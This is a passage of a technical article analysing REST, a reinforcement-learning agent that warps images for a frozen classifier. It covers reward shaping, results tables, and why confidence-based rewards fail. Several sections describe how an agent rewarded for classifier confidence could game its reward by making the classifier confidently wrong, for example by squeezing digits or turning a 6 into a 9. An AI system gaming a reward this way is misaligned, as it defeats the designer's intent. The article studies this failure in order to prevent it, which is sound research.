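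REST has to violate this condition, because with a final potential of zero every episode's reward would total $-\log c_1$ and the agent would have nothing to learn. The leftover term that Grześ removes, $\log c_{T+1}$, is what REST's agent has to maximize. The $\log c$ reward can be split into a final reward of $\log c_{T+1}$ and a shaping reward that follows Grześ's rule. On the last step the shaping reward is $0 - \log c_T$, and adding the final reward gives $\log c_{T+1} - \log c_T$, which is Kim and colleagues' formula. The theorem therefore applies, and the best policy under the step-by-step reward is also the best policy for an agent that receives only the final reward. The step-by-step version gives the agent feedback sooner. Under either version, the best policy maximizes the average final reward, which is the same as minimizing cross-entropy, the usual training error of a classifier.

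The result holds even though $c$ depends on the correct label, which the policy never sees, because the sum telescopes along every path regardless of what the agent observes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar deal with a similar case, in which agents see only a small part of the grid while the potential depends on all of it.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to using a constant potential. For REST's penalty of 1 per step, that potential is $1/(1-\gamma)$. In a task that never ends, the penalty would lower every policy's total reward equally, so it wouldn't change which policy is best. But REST's training episodes end as soon as the agent succeeds, so each step it saves avoids a penalty of 1. If the agent has no chance of correcting an image, its total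 penalty is 10 whatever it does, so the penalty can't help it choose between warps.

### What happened when Kim and colleagues compared the rewards

Kim and colleagues trained agents with both rewards on five families of warped MNIST digits and averaged five runs of each experiment.

| Warps applied to the digits | Accuracy, $\log c$ | Accuracy, $\log(1-c)$ | Test steps, $\log c$ | Test steps, $\log(1-c)$ |
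|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 97.6% | 97.6% | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| Rotation, scaling | 96.2% | 96.2% | 1.37 | 1.31 |
| Rotation, shear | 94.9% | 95.7% | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| Rotation, scaling, shear | 94.2% | 93.4% | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Rotation, scaling, shear, shift | 35.65% | 81.69% | 7.91 | 3.00 |

The choice of reward hardly matters on the four easier families. The largest gap in accuracy is 0.8 points, which occurs twice, once in favor of each reward. This would be expected if most digits need only one or two warps, because few steps could be wasted.

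Once shifts are included, the $\log c$ reward lowers accuracy by 46 points, to 35.65%. Episodes averaged 7.91 steps, so most probably ran to the limit of ten or close to it, and testing took 157 seconds instead of 64. The agent still learned something, since the classifier alone gets only 18% of these digits right. But Kim and colleagues don't report the spread across the five runs, so the average could reflect five mediocre agents, or one or two good ones and several that learned nothing.

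The per-step penalty may help PPO learn. Without it, an agent that is likely to eventually correct the digit gets the same total reward whether it makes the right warp now or three steps later. The advantage of making the warp now is then close to zero, which gives PPO little to learn from. With the penalty, making it now gives a total reward 3 higher than waiting.

However, the two rewards also use different logarithms, which could explain the gap just as well. On badly warped digits, the true-label probability is often very small, and the $\log c$ reward can then change a lot while the classifier stays just as wrong. With this reward, a chance rise from 0.001 to 0.02 earns more than six times as much as a rise from 0.6 to 0.95. The $\log(1-c)$ reward hardly changes when such small probabilities shift. Separating the two explanations would require training one agent on $\log c$ with the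 charge and another on $\log(1-c)$ without it, and Kim and colleagues did neither.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the $\log c$ reward can work over long episodes. Azimi and colleagues compared three rewards for their image-warping agent in episodes of 20 steps. The best was the drop in the classifier's loss from one step to the next, which equals the $\log c$ reward if the loss is cross-entropy. The worst was the negated loss, given at every step. That reward doesn't telescope, and it penalizes slowness because the penalties add up while the loss is high. Azimi and colleagues think it did worse because it doesn't measure the change an action made. The differences were small, and their setting was easier than REST's because the agent had a memory and the classifier learned alongside it. Still, their result makes it less likely that the $\log c$ reward alone caused REST's agent to fail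 on the hardest digits.

### Two meanings of "confidence score"

Kim and colleagues call $c$ the confidence score throughout and write that they train REST to increase it. This wording makes it easy to miss that $c$ is the probability of the true label during training and the largest class probability only when REST is in use.

The tilted 7 from the beginning shows how much this matters. The classifier gave "1" a probability of 0.69 and "7" 0.25. Suppose one warp turns the digit upright, and another squeezes it until it looks even more like a 1. The last two columns give the $\log(1-c)$ reward under each meaning of $c$. The probabilities for the squeezed digit are invented.

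| Warp | Probability of "7" | Largest probability | Reward if $c$ is the true-label probability | Reward if $c$ is confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.90 | 0.90, for "7" | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Squeezed | 0.02 | 0.97, for "1" | −1.27 | 1.34 |

If the reward is based on the true-label probability, the agent's reward falls when it makes the classifier confidently wrong. If the reward used the classifier's confidence instead, the agent would receive ten times as much for the squeezed digit as for the upright one.

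After training, the classifier's confidence only determines when to stop transforming the image. The stopping rule can accept a digit that the classifier misreads, but this doesn't train the policy to produce more such digits.

The switch wastes part of the training. The agent can practise recovering from a confident wrong answer during training, but in use such an answer ends the loop.

### Training without labels

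An agent that didn't need labels could learn from real photos of crumpled number plates and keep learning while in use. The obvious way to build one is to include the classifier's confidence in the reward as well.

For many images, rewarding confidence would give the same result as rewarding the true-label probability, because the two are equal when the classifier's top class is correct both before and after a warp. The rewards differ when the classifier is wrong, and those are the images that need correcting. Without an agent, the classifier in Kim and colleagues' experiments misclassifies 31% of the rotated digits and 82% of those with all four kinds of warp. On these images, an agent rewarded for confidence could earn a reward by increasing the classifier's confidence in a wrong class.

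The sum would still telescope, but the total would now depend on the classifier's final confidence, whether or not the class was correct. The penalty per step would also favour whichever class the agent could reach fastest. REST limits each warp, but six turns of 30 degrees still make a 6 into a 9, and the agent would be penalised only for the steps, not for the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues tried a reward based on mutual information, a different measure of uncertainty, and on the hardest digits it left accuracy below that of the classifier alone.

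A designer who has undistorted images but no labels could do better by using the classifier's prediction on each image before distortion as its label. The reward would then be based on the probability of that class, so an agent that turned a 7 into a convincing 1 would receive a lower reward. The classifier is right on 99% of ordinary MNIST digits, so only about 1 in 100 of these labels would be wrong. This would not work for photographs of plates that were already crumpled, because there is no undamaged version to classify.

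## How much accuracy has the method recovered?

When its reward used labels, REST recovered about four fifths of the accuracy lost to warping on digits, and about half on photographs of objects. Kim and colleagues tested it on four collections of small images, each with ten classes: MNIST, SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs), and CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (both photographs of animals and vehicles). For each, they froze a convolutional network that already classified the ordinary images well, warped the images at random, and compared the network's accuracy with and without the agent.

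| Collection | Undistorted | Rotated, classifier alone | Rotated, with REST | All four warps, classifier alone | All four warps, with REST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 69.28% | 97.63% | 17.99% | 85.05% |
| SVHN | 96.03% | 59.96% | 89.38% | 26.09% | 83.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.78% | 51.58% | 74.33% | 32.09% | 60.27% |
| STL-10 | 77.59% | 41.57% | 62.24% | 30.90% | 53.20% |

The gain in percentage points can mislead. REST added 28 points on rotated MNIST digits and also 28 points on CIFAR-10 pictures with all four warps, but the digits ended up almost as readable as undistorted ones, while the classifier still misread two in five of the photographs. A fairer measure is the share of the lost accuracy that the agent won back:

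$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{a_{\text{REST}} - a_{\text{warped}}}{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{warped}}}$$

For MNIST with all four warps, this is (85.05 − 17.99) / (99 − 17.99), or about 83%.

| Collection | Rotation | Rotation, scaling | Rotation, shear | Rotation, scaling, shear | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 92% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| SVHN | 82% | 81% | 82% | 76% | 83% |
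| CIFAR-10 | 54% | 52% | 47% | 47% | 46% |
| STL-10 | 57% | 53% | 51% | 47% | 48% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that REST's advantage over the classifier alone grows as the warps get more complex. On MNIST, the gain does rise, from 28 to 67 percentage points, but the share of lost accuracy recovered falls because the harder warps do more damage. On CIFAR-10, the gain stays between 20 and 23 points until the warps include shifts.

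The 85.05% is also probably a little high. In the comparison of rewards, five agents trained in the same way averaged 81.69%, which would put the share recovered at 79%. On the four easier families, the two sets of results differ by less than a percentage point.

### Why photographs of objects recover less

Kim and colleagues don't discuss the gap between digits and objects. The difficulty of real photographs doesn't fully explain it, because SVHN also consists of real photographs, and REST recovered as much accuracy there as on MNIST with all four warps.

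One likely cause is that digits have a standard pose and few shapes. A bird may be perched, flying or facing the camera, so its tilt is harder to estimate, and REST's policy has only two convolutional layers for estimating it. The shares for rotation alone, 54% and 57%, fit this explanation because they show that the problem occurs even without other warps.

Another reason is that part of the picture is lost, and no agent can restore it. An MNIST digit has a black border, so a moderate shift removes little or no ink, but an object often fills the frame. Rotating a square picture by 45 degrees pushes 17% of its area out of view, and shifting a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 picture by 6 pixels both across and down removes 34%. House numbers are less affected because the digit to be read is in the middle of the crop.

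A simple way to separate the agent's mistakes from this permanent damage would be to apply the exact inverse of each warp and measure the classifier's accuracy. If it reached, say, 70% on the fully warped CIFAR-10 pictures, then REST's 60% would mean it had recovered about three quarters of the recoverable accuracy, not 46%. Kim and colleagues don't report this ceiling, so the figures for photographs are best read as a lower bound on how well the agent corrects what can be corrected.

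### Combinations of warps the agent has not met

In the experiments so far, the training and test warps came from the same ranges. Kim and colleagues also ran a harder test on MNIST, in which they trained on some combinations of warps and tested on the rest. Each combination rotated the digit left or right, made it larger or smaller, and shifted it in one of four directions, which gives 16 combinations. The warps were also stronger than before, with rotations of 50 to 60 degrees.

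When trained on 12 of the 16 combinations of distortions, a spatial transformer did better than REST on the other four. With fewer combinations in training, the spatial transformer and an ordinary convolutional network both got much worse, while REST's accuracy fell only slightly. Judging by this experiment, the spatial transformer is the better choice if the designer can anticipate most of the distortions and is free to train the classifier. REST does better when the training distortions cover little of the range encountered later.

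The test used new combinations of familiar distortions, which is narrower than "unknown transformations", the phrase Kim and colleagues use for it. An agent trained on enlarged digits tilted left and shrunken digits tilted right has already seen both enlargement and a right tilt before it meets an enlarged digit tilted right. Nobody has tested REST on a new kind of distortion, such as perspective or a bent surface.

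### A thousand training images

In the remaining experiment, Kim and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 warped digits, which hardly reduced REST's accuracy. They compared REST with two networks trained on the same 1,000 digits and two more trained on those plus the 55,000 ordinary MNIST digits.

| Trained on | Rotation | Rotation, scaling, shear | All four warps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, 1,000 warped | 87.24% | 70.97% | 38.16% |
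| Convolutional network, 1,000 warped + 55,000 ordinary | 88.69% | 76.58% | 39.92% |
| Spatial transformer, 1,000 warped | 55.95% | 27.83% | 14.94% |
| Spatial transformer, 1,000 warped + 55,000 ordinary | 93.63% | 85.39% | 80.80% |
| REST, 1,000 warped | 97.02% | 92.79% | 83.18% |

The fair comparison is with the spatial transformer trained with the extra digits, because REST's frozen classifier had also learned from ordinary MNIST. REST beats it by 3.4 points on rotated digits and by 7.4 points on digits with rotation, scaling and shear, both well beyond the variation between REST's own runs. On digits with all four warps, the lead is only 2.4 points. That is smaller than the gap between REST's headline result and its five-run average, so the two methods are closer to a tie there.

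Kim and colleagues credit exploration for both this result and the one on new combinations. The agent's warps include random noise during training, so a digit that started tilted 40 degrees to the left may end up too far to the right, too small, or against the edge. The agent then has to practise on that version too, and some versions combine warps in ways the designer did not include.

This is plausible, and the noise is large enough. For rotation, a typical draw would be about 30 degrees from the network's output. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of exploration, and two other differences probably matter as well.

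The bigger one is the ready-made classifier. On all four warps, REST leads the spatial transformer trained on 1,000 digits by 68 points. Giving the spatial transformer the 55,000 ordinary digits closes 66 of them. Nearly all of that lead therefore came from knowing what upright digits look like, which has nothing to do with exploration. (The ordinary network gained less than 2 points from the same digits, presumably because it can't turn a warped digit into an upright one and so can't make use of them.)

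REST can also revise its corrections up to ten times, while the spatial transformer warps an image only once. Lin and Lucey cut the error rate by two thirds by warping images repeatedly, without any exploration.

Giving the spatial transformer freshly warped copies of the same 1,000 digits in every round of training would test the explanation directly. If it caught up with REST, that would show that exploration acts as extra data and that a designer can get the same benefit more easily with ordinary augmentation. Kim and colleagues didn't try this. Their tables also omit the most obvious alternative for someone who can retrain the classifier, a network trained on warped versions of all 55,000 digits.

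### What the experiments leave out

Every distortion in these tests is synthetic and belongs to the family of warps that the agent can apply, so some sequence of actions always restores the original image, apart from lost edges and blur. No combination of rotation, scaling, shear and shift can flatten a dent in the crumpled number plate that motivates the work, because a dent bends part of a digit and leaves the rest alone. Kim and colleagues suggest adding other operations, such as noise reduction and white balance, as future work.

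The test images, like the training images, are all badly warped, and in the table of results for photographs the entries for REST on undistorted images are blank. In practice most images may need no correction at all, and then a small loss on good images can outweigh a large gain on bad ones. If a fraction $f$ of the images are warped and REST gains $g$ points on those, it breaks even when it costs

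$$h = \frac{f}{1-f}\,g$$

points on the others. Suppose 5% of the pictures reaching a CIFAR-10 classifier are rotated. REST gains 22.75 points on them, so a drop of 1.2 points in clean accuracy would cancel the whole benefit. Lindner and colleagues later measured losses on undistorted images for a related method, so the question is a practical one.

### Later agents that learn from the classifier

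A year after REST, Azimi and colleagues compared their warping agent with a spatial transformer on images of digits and clothing surrounded by clutter. They used two classifiers, a weak one with two fully connected layers and LeNet, a stronger convolutional network.

| Classifier and task | Alone | With spatial transformer | With agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, digits | 54.01% | 94.49% | 96.83% |
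| Weak, clothing | 30.74% | 62.54% | 71.61% |
| LeNet, digits | 95.94% | 97.72% | 98.29% |
| LeNet, clothing | 72.40% | 77.38% | 83.27% |

The agent was more accurate in every comparison, by 6 to 9 points on clothing, and longer episodes improved its accuracy. These results support the idea that a sequence of learned warps can beat a single one. They can't show how much a frozen classifier would gain, because Azimi and colleagues trained their classifier along with the agent.

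Navala's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Enhancing Image Classification with Temporally Aware Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms for Real-Time Applications* (2024), is closer to the frozen setting, though its agent changes the lighting instead of the geometry. The thesis simulates a camera pointed at items from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The classifier is MobileNetV2, a compact network that Navala first adapted to clothing. The agent shines a pattern of light on the item, the classifier returns its ten class probabilities, and the agent chooses the next pattern.

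An action consists of 64 numbers, each setting the strength of one broad wave of light and dark across the picture. The simulation multiplies the picture by the resulting pattern, then adds photon-counting noise, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that collects 100 electrons varies by about 10%, and one that collects 25 varies by about 20%, so dim areas are noisier relative to their brightness.

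This agent's state consists of the ten probabilities and its previous action, 74 numbers in all. Unlike REST's agent, it never receives the image. In one version, the state passes through a gated recurrent unit, a small network that carries information from one step to the next. The agent is trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that maximizes reward plus a bonus for varied choices. Soft actor-critic can reuse old experience, whereas PPO needs fresh data.

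With Navala's settings, the reward for each step is

$$R = \Delta p + 0.25\,(10 - P) + C$$

where $\Delta p$ is the change in confidence, $P$ is the power of the light, and $C$ is 1 if the predicted label is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Suppose confidence rises from 0.85 to 0.94 at a power of 8. The agent earns 0.09 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.59 if the label is correct, and −0.41 if it isn't. Confidence is in the formula, but the label matters far more, so becoming confidently wrong does not pay.

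The power term is a weak point. Navala describes 10 as a limit on power, but the formula rewards every reduction, however dark the picture already is. If confidence doesn't change, an agent that switched off the light and got the label wrong would earn 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, the same as for a correct label at a power of 8. The reported accuracy suggests that the agent didn't learn to do this, but it easily could with different weights.

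After 25 iterations, the agent reached 94.2% accuracy on 10,000 test images without the recurrent unit that gives it memory, and 95.3% with it. An earlier algorithm by Jacques Noom, which calculates the lighting pattern that would best distinguish the classes, reached 92.2%. The agent settled after 12 iterations without memory and 15 with it, while Noom's method hadn't settled after 25. The comparison reflects the lighting available to each method as well as learning, since Noom's method picks from five brightness levels for each block of the picture and the agent can set its 64 numbers freely.

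Navala gives no accuracy for the classifier under plain, even light, so the share recovered can't be calculated. The thesis does list a "classification probability" for each class at the first and last iteration. The last-iteration values average 94.2% and 95.3% for the two agents, the same as their overall accuracies, so the lists probably record accuracy by class. If they do, the agents started from 85.7% and 83.5%, and adjusting the light gained them about 8 and 12 points. Even then, the starting point would be the first pattern of light in the loop, not a well-lit photograph.

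### Is there a successor from 2025 or 2026?

REST appears to have no published replication. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to train an agent to transform images for a frozen classifier using a reward based on that classifier's output. Researchers have instead applied the idea to related tasks.

The most similar method works on satellite images. In *Adaptive Remote Sensing Image Enhancement for KOMPSAT Imagery*, Lee, Ju and colleagues (2026) train an agent with PPO to choose among eight filters, such as sharpening and contrast correction, or end the episode. The frozen network performs segmentation, labeling every pixel with a class such as road, forest or building. Its score is the mean intersection over union, which divides the area where prediction and truth overlap by the area that either covers, for each class, and averages the results. The reward depends on the change in this score,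 so training needs correct labels, as it does in REST.

Lee and colleagues use two rewards, one of which multiplies improvements by 20 and losses by only 5. Raising the score from 0.50 to 0.52 earns 0.4, and letting it fall back subtracts 0.1. On its own, this would reward the agent for repeatedly raising and lowering the score, a flaw that potential-based rewards avoid. Lee and colleagues limit the problem by preventing the agent from using the same filter twice. They report consistent improvements on images that they had degraded with haze, blur, noise and similar effects. However, their policy uses the segmentation network's internal features, so the method wouldn't work with a black-box network.

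*AdaptiveISP* (2024) had already applied a similar method to object detection. Its agent decides how to turn a camera's raw data into a picture. The agent is trained on feedback from a fixed detector, YOLO-v3, and is penalized for slow processing steps.

Two other recent agents are also used for classification, but each differs from REST in another part of its design. *Adaptive sampling using variational autoencoder and reinforcement learning* (2025) rewards an agent for classification performance, but the agent chooses where to measure next and doesn't alter an image. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), an agent trained with PPO selects and transforms parts of an image and decides when to stop, but the classifier is trained with the agent rather than staying frozen.

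Confidence as a guide for a frozen classifier has survived best without an agent. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, photograph a scene with up to 27 combinations of camera settings and keep the shot that the classifier is most confident about. They tested this on 1,000 pictures under six kinds of real lighting. Averaged over twelve classifiers, accuracy was 34.2% with the camera's automatic exposure and 59.8% with the most confident shot. Choosing the best setting for each picture with knowledge of the label would have given 77.3%, so confidence captured about 59% of the possible gain. (The 77.3% includes some luck, because a classifier with 27 attempts will sometimes hit the right label by chance.)

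This study is better evidence than REST in one respect, because the distortions came from real light and a real camera. It doesn't show that an agent could learn to find the good settings. Baek and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only as future work, for deciding which settings to try. Two later systems use other methods. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes several shots and combines the classifier's most decisive predictions by vote, with no training. *ADEPT* (2026), which adjusts a camera for estimating distances, replaces confidence with a learned prediction of how risky each shot is and uses a statistical search to choose the next exposure.

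## Why can confidence rise while the answer gets worse?

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues trained REST with a reward that measured only the classifier's uncertainty and did not use the correct label. In their example, the agent turned a tilted 3 in the wrong direction, and the classifier labeled the result a 7. Its uncertainty was lower than for the tilted 3, so the agent earned a positive reward for making the image worse.

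Their measure of uncertainty was mutual information, which they estimated with dropout. Dropout switches off a random part of a network on each run. Networks normally use it only in training, but if it stays on afterwards, the same image produces slightly different class probabilities every time. (Someone has to switch it on inside the classifier, so this isn't quite a black-box method.) Kim and colleagues ran each image through the classifier 30 times. If $p_i$ stands for the class probabilities from run $i$, the mutual information is approximately

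$$I \approx H\Big(\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30} p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the separate predictions. The difference is large when each run gives one class a high probability but that class varies between runs. It is zero when all 30 runs give the same probabilities, whichever class is most probable.

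The reward was the decrease in $\log I$, minus 1 for each step. Here is an invented example with two runs instead of 30 and only two classes, "3" and "7". The last column gives the $\log(1-c)$ reward that REST normally uses, where $c$ is the average probability of "3".

| Image | Probability of "3", run 1 | Run 2 | Mutual information | Reward from mutual information | Reward from true-label probability |
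|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted 3, before the warp | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.205 | | |
| Turned the wrong way | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 2.80 | −1.84 |
| Turned upright | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.0054 | 2.63 | 1.30 |

The two rewards have opposite signs for the wrong turn. Mutual information is slightly higher for the wrong turn than for the right one, because the two runs agree slightly more on the wrong answer.

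Kim and colleagues then trained agents on the same five families of warped digits as before.

| Warps | Classifier alone | Mutual information | Mutual information and predicted class | True-label probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 69.28% | 95.52% | 97.32% | 97.63% |
| Rotation, scaling | 65.52% | 90.31% | 96.62% | 96.30% |
| Rotation, shear | 56.52% | 91.02% | 95.45% | 94.81% |
| Rotation, scaling, shear | 53.95% | 87.99% | 95.15% | 93.20% |
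| All four | 17.99% | 11.58% | 80.37% | 85.05% |

The reward without labels did surprisingly well on the four easier families, recovering 88% of the accuracy lost to rotation. But on digits with all four warps, it left the classifier with 11.58% accuracy, which is close to random guessing among ten classes and worse than using no agent.

The most likely explanation is that greater certainty usually strengthens whichever class the classifier already favours. On the easier families, that class is right for more than half of the digits, but with all four warps it is usually wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent wasn't learning at all on these digits. It may instead have learned the wrong thing, but we can't tell from the accuracy, because random warps would lower it too.

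Their fix was to take the predicted class into account and reverse the sign of the change where appropriate, so that the agent is penalized for growing more certain of a wrong class. In the invented case, the wrong turn would then receive a reward of −4.80. This fix brought accuracy on the hardest family to 80.37%. But identifying a wrong prediction requires the correct label, so the fix gives up the advantage of training without labels.

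### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, can be highly confident about inputs far from their training data. A ReLU network is built from units that replace negative numbers with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant.

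If all the pixel values of an image are multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, the image eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others widens without limit. Suppose the logits are $\alpha$ for "1" and $0.5\alpha + 2$ for "7". At $\alpha = 1$, the classifier gives "7" a probability of 0.82. At $\alpha = 4$, the two classes are equally likely, and at $\alpha = 20$, the probability of "1" is 0.9997. The theorem covers almost every starting image and needs only a mild condition on the network's weights. Rescaling the logits by a fixed factor doesn't help, because the gap still grows without limit.

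As Hein and his co-authors point out, this doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. A warp doesn't brighten an image anyway. Their measurements on valid images are more relevant to a correcting agent. The table gives the average confidence of two ordinary classifiers.

| Pictures shown | MNIST digit classifier | CIFAR-10 object classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test images of the familiar kind | 0.991 | 0.949 |
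| Unrelated images (handwritten characters; house numbers) | 0.821 | 0.800 |
| Smoothed random noise | 0.463 | 0.825 |
| The same noise, adjusted to raise confidence | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the first three rows, confidence falls on strange pictures, though often not by much. For the last row, the researchers changed each pixel of the noise images by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which raised confidence to its maximum. A real digit then got a higher confidence than the adjusted noise in only about 3% of comparisons. So low confidence was a usable warning sign for the digit classifier until someone optimised the image to raise it, which is what an agent rewarded for confidence does.

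Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence around noise images. On MNIST, average confidence on the adjusted noise fell to 0.162, and the error rate on ordinary digits rose only from 0.51% to 0.66%. The method requires retraining, so it can't be used on a frozen classifier.

Newer image classifiers are somewhat less overconfident on distorted pictures. Hekler and colleagues found that older architectures go from overconfident to extremely overconfident as corruption gets worse, while ConvNeXt stays underconfident even on severely corrupted images. On ImageNet-V2, a second set of test photographs, the calibration error of three recent models fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while that of three older ones rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. In models that combine several kinds of input, such as pictures and sound, however, confidence falls far too slowly as more of the input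 is corrupted, according to the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026). When these models reasoned step by step, six of eight had confidence at or near 100% at every level of corruption.

### Pictures that raise confidence and show nothing

Adjusting the noise required gradients, which a black box doesn't provide. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) had already shown that the classifier's outputs are enough. It used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps any that beat the current best confidence for some class. In fewer than 50 rounds, the algorithm produced images that an MNIST classifier assigned to a digit with 99.99% confidence, though to a person they looked like static or abstract patterns.

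The patterns had some relation to the digits. Images that the classifier labeled 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those it labeled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The search only had to find features that separate one digit from the others and didn't have to produce the whole digit.

ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, was harder. Changing pixels independently reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, though regular patterns reached 88.11% after 5,000. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the work on later networks and found that the problem persisted. Independent pixel changes gave about 26% in its rerun on the original network, but 95.08% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The paper also tested a much simpler search, which starts from a black canvas, changes one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change if confidence in the chosen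 class rises. After 50,000 queries for each class, median confidence was 99.61% on the transformer, with 3.62% of the pixels changed, and 98.02% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with only 1.25% changed.

Teaching the networks to recognise such images as a separate class did not stop the search either. With a larger budget of 150,000 queries, the search reached 99.72% on the retrained ResNet-50. The weakness extends to CLIP, which matches pictures with text. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger (2023) found single images that score highly for many unrelated descriptions.

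The optimisers in these experiments had almost complete freedom to change the image, while REST's agent has little. Any sequence of its warps amounts to a single affine warp with six free numbers, whereas an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the agent can't produce static. It can still exploit the classifier in some of the same ways. REST can narrow a digit to 0.9 of its width at each step, so ten steps shrink a digit from 20 pixels wide to about 7. Almost any digit squeezed that much starts to look like a vertical bar, the feature that raised confidence in "1". A confidence reward is riskier for an agent that can also add noise, sharpen edges or apply patterns of light, because that agent has more freedom.

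### When the edit changes the right answer

If an agent turns a 6 into a 9, the classifier can be confident, well calibrated and correct about the transformed image, and the system still gives the wrong answer. A better classifier would not help, and would probably be even more confident in the 9.

The problem is clearest with a 6 lying on its side, which a quarter turn can make into a good 6 or a good 9, depending on the direction. Confidence doesn't show which is right, so the choice has to come from knowledge of how the picture was distorted. If plates are rarely bent by more than 50 degrees, the smaller correction is more likely to be right. REST's agent can learn this in training, because all its practice digits start between 20 and 50 degrees off and the true-label reward penalizes a turn in the wrong direction.

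A plate reader that also handles letters has more characters to confuse, because M becomes W when turned upside down and N becomes Z after a quarter turn. Photographs of animals and vehicles are less prone to this confusion, since no rotation makes a cat look like a truck.

A simple precaution is to limit the total correction, since REST limits only the individual steps. Capping the total rotation at, say, 60 degrees would prevent the agent from turning a 6 into a 9 while still letting it undo every rotation in the training set. The agent could still squeeze a 7 into a 1, so the designer would need a similar cap on every parameter.

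### Ranking versions of one picture

What a correcting agent needs from confidence can be written as a probability. Take an image and warp it in many ways. Let $v^+$ be a random version that the classifier assigns to the image's original class, and $v^-$ a random version that it doesn't. With $C$ as the confidence, define

$$W = P\big(C(v^+) > C(v^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(C(v^+) = C(v^-)\big)$$

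If $W = 1$, every correctly classified version has higher confidence than every misclassified one, and if $W = 0.5$, confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart. Correctness is judged against the original class, so if a 6 has become a 9, classifying it as a 9 counts as an error even though the label matches the transformed image.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still have a $W$ of 0.5. Suppose it correctly classifies 90% of the versions of any neat digit, always with confidence 0.9, and 20% of the versions of any messy digit, always with confidence 0.2. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but $W$ is 0.5 because confidence never varies between versions of the same digit. Recalibrating by rescaling the logits won't reliably improve $W$ either. With two classes, rescaling doesn't change how the versions rank by confidence. With more classes, it may swap some pairs,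 which could raise or lower $W$.

Researchers have measured this difference in language models, which can answer the same question many times. The answers correspond to the versions. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of scoring confidence in each answer. They computed how often the correct answer scored higher than an incorrect answer to the same question, a measure close to $W$.

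| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | Correct answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| The model rates its answer 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| The model rates its answer from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| Probability of the rating "1" | 0.030 | 62.3% |

The best-calibrated score was the worst at ranking.

The usual tests of whether confidence detects errors have a similar weakness, because they pool all the answers. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one confidence measure ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one in 79.9% of pooled pairs, but in only 58.3% of pairs of answers to the same question. Those same-question pairs made up less than 1% of the total, so the pooled figure mostly reflected the difference between easy and hard questions. The same would happen with images, because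 a classifier can have high confidence on clear photographs and low confidence on blurred ones, and still give no useful guidance on which way to rotate a particular photograph.

Kim and colleagues don't report $W$ for warped digits, though it would be easy to measure. The best indirect evidence for image classifiers is the camera experiment by Baek and colleagues, where choosing the shot with the highest classifier confidence achieved more than half of the possible gain in accuracy. That would be hard to explain if $W$ were near 0.5 for changes of exposure. Rotations and stretches could be different because, unlike darkening a photograph, they can turn one digit into another.

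### Why trying more versions can backfire

Even a very good ranking can fail if there are many wrong versions. Suppose one version of a digit is read correctly, and each misread version has a 2% chance of getting a higher confidence. This means $W = 0.98$, far better than any figure above. If the system picks the most confident version, the chance that one of $n$ misread versions wins is

$$1 - 0.98^{\,n}$$

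This is about 10% for 5 misread versions and about 70% for 60. With $W = 0.6$, 5 misread versions would win 92% of the time.

This overstates the danger because it assumes that each misread version has an independent chance. Two rotations that differ by a few degrees look almost the same, so their confidences tend to rise and fall together, and 60 similar versions may amount to a handful of separate chances. There are usually several correctly read versions, and a misread one needs higher confidence than all of them. Adding versions can also help, because the first few may not include a good one. But the benefit levels off once a good version is available, while the risk of a confident mistake keeps growing.

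REST is fairly well protected from this problem in use because it stops at the first version of the image that exceeds its confidence threshold, and it averaged only 3 steps on the hardest digits. If each misread version had a 2% chance of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one of three would pass is less than 6%.

An agent trained on confidence is much more vulnerable to this problem than a search, which makes its mistakes one image at a time. The agent tries hundreds of thousands of warps and learns to repeat those that received the most reward. If squeezing digits into bars reliably raises confidence, the agent will learn to do this, even to digits it has never seen.

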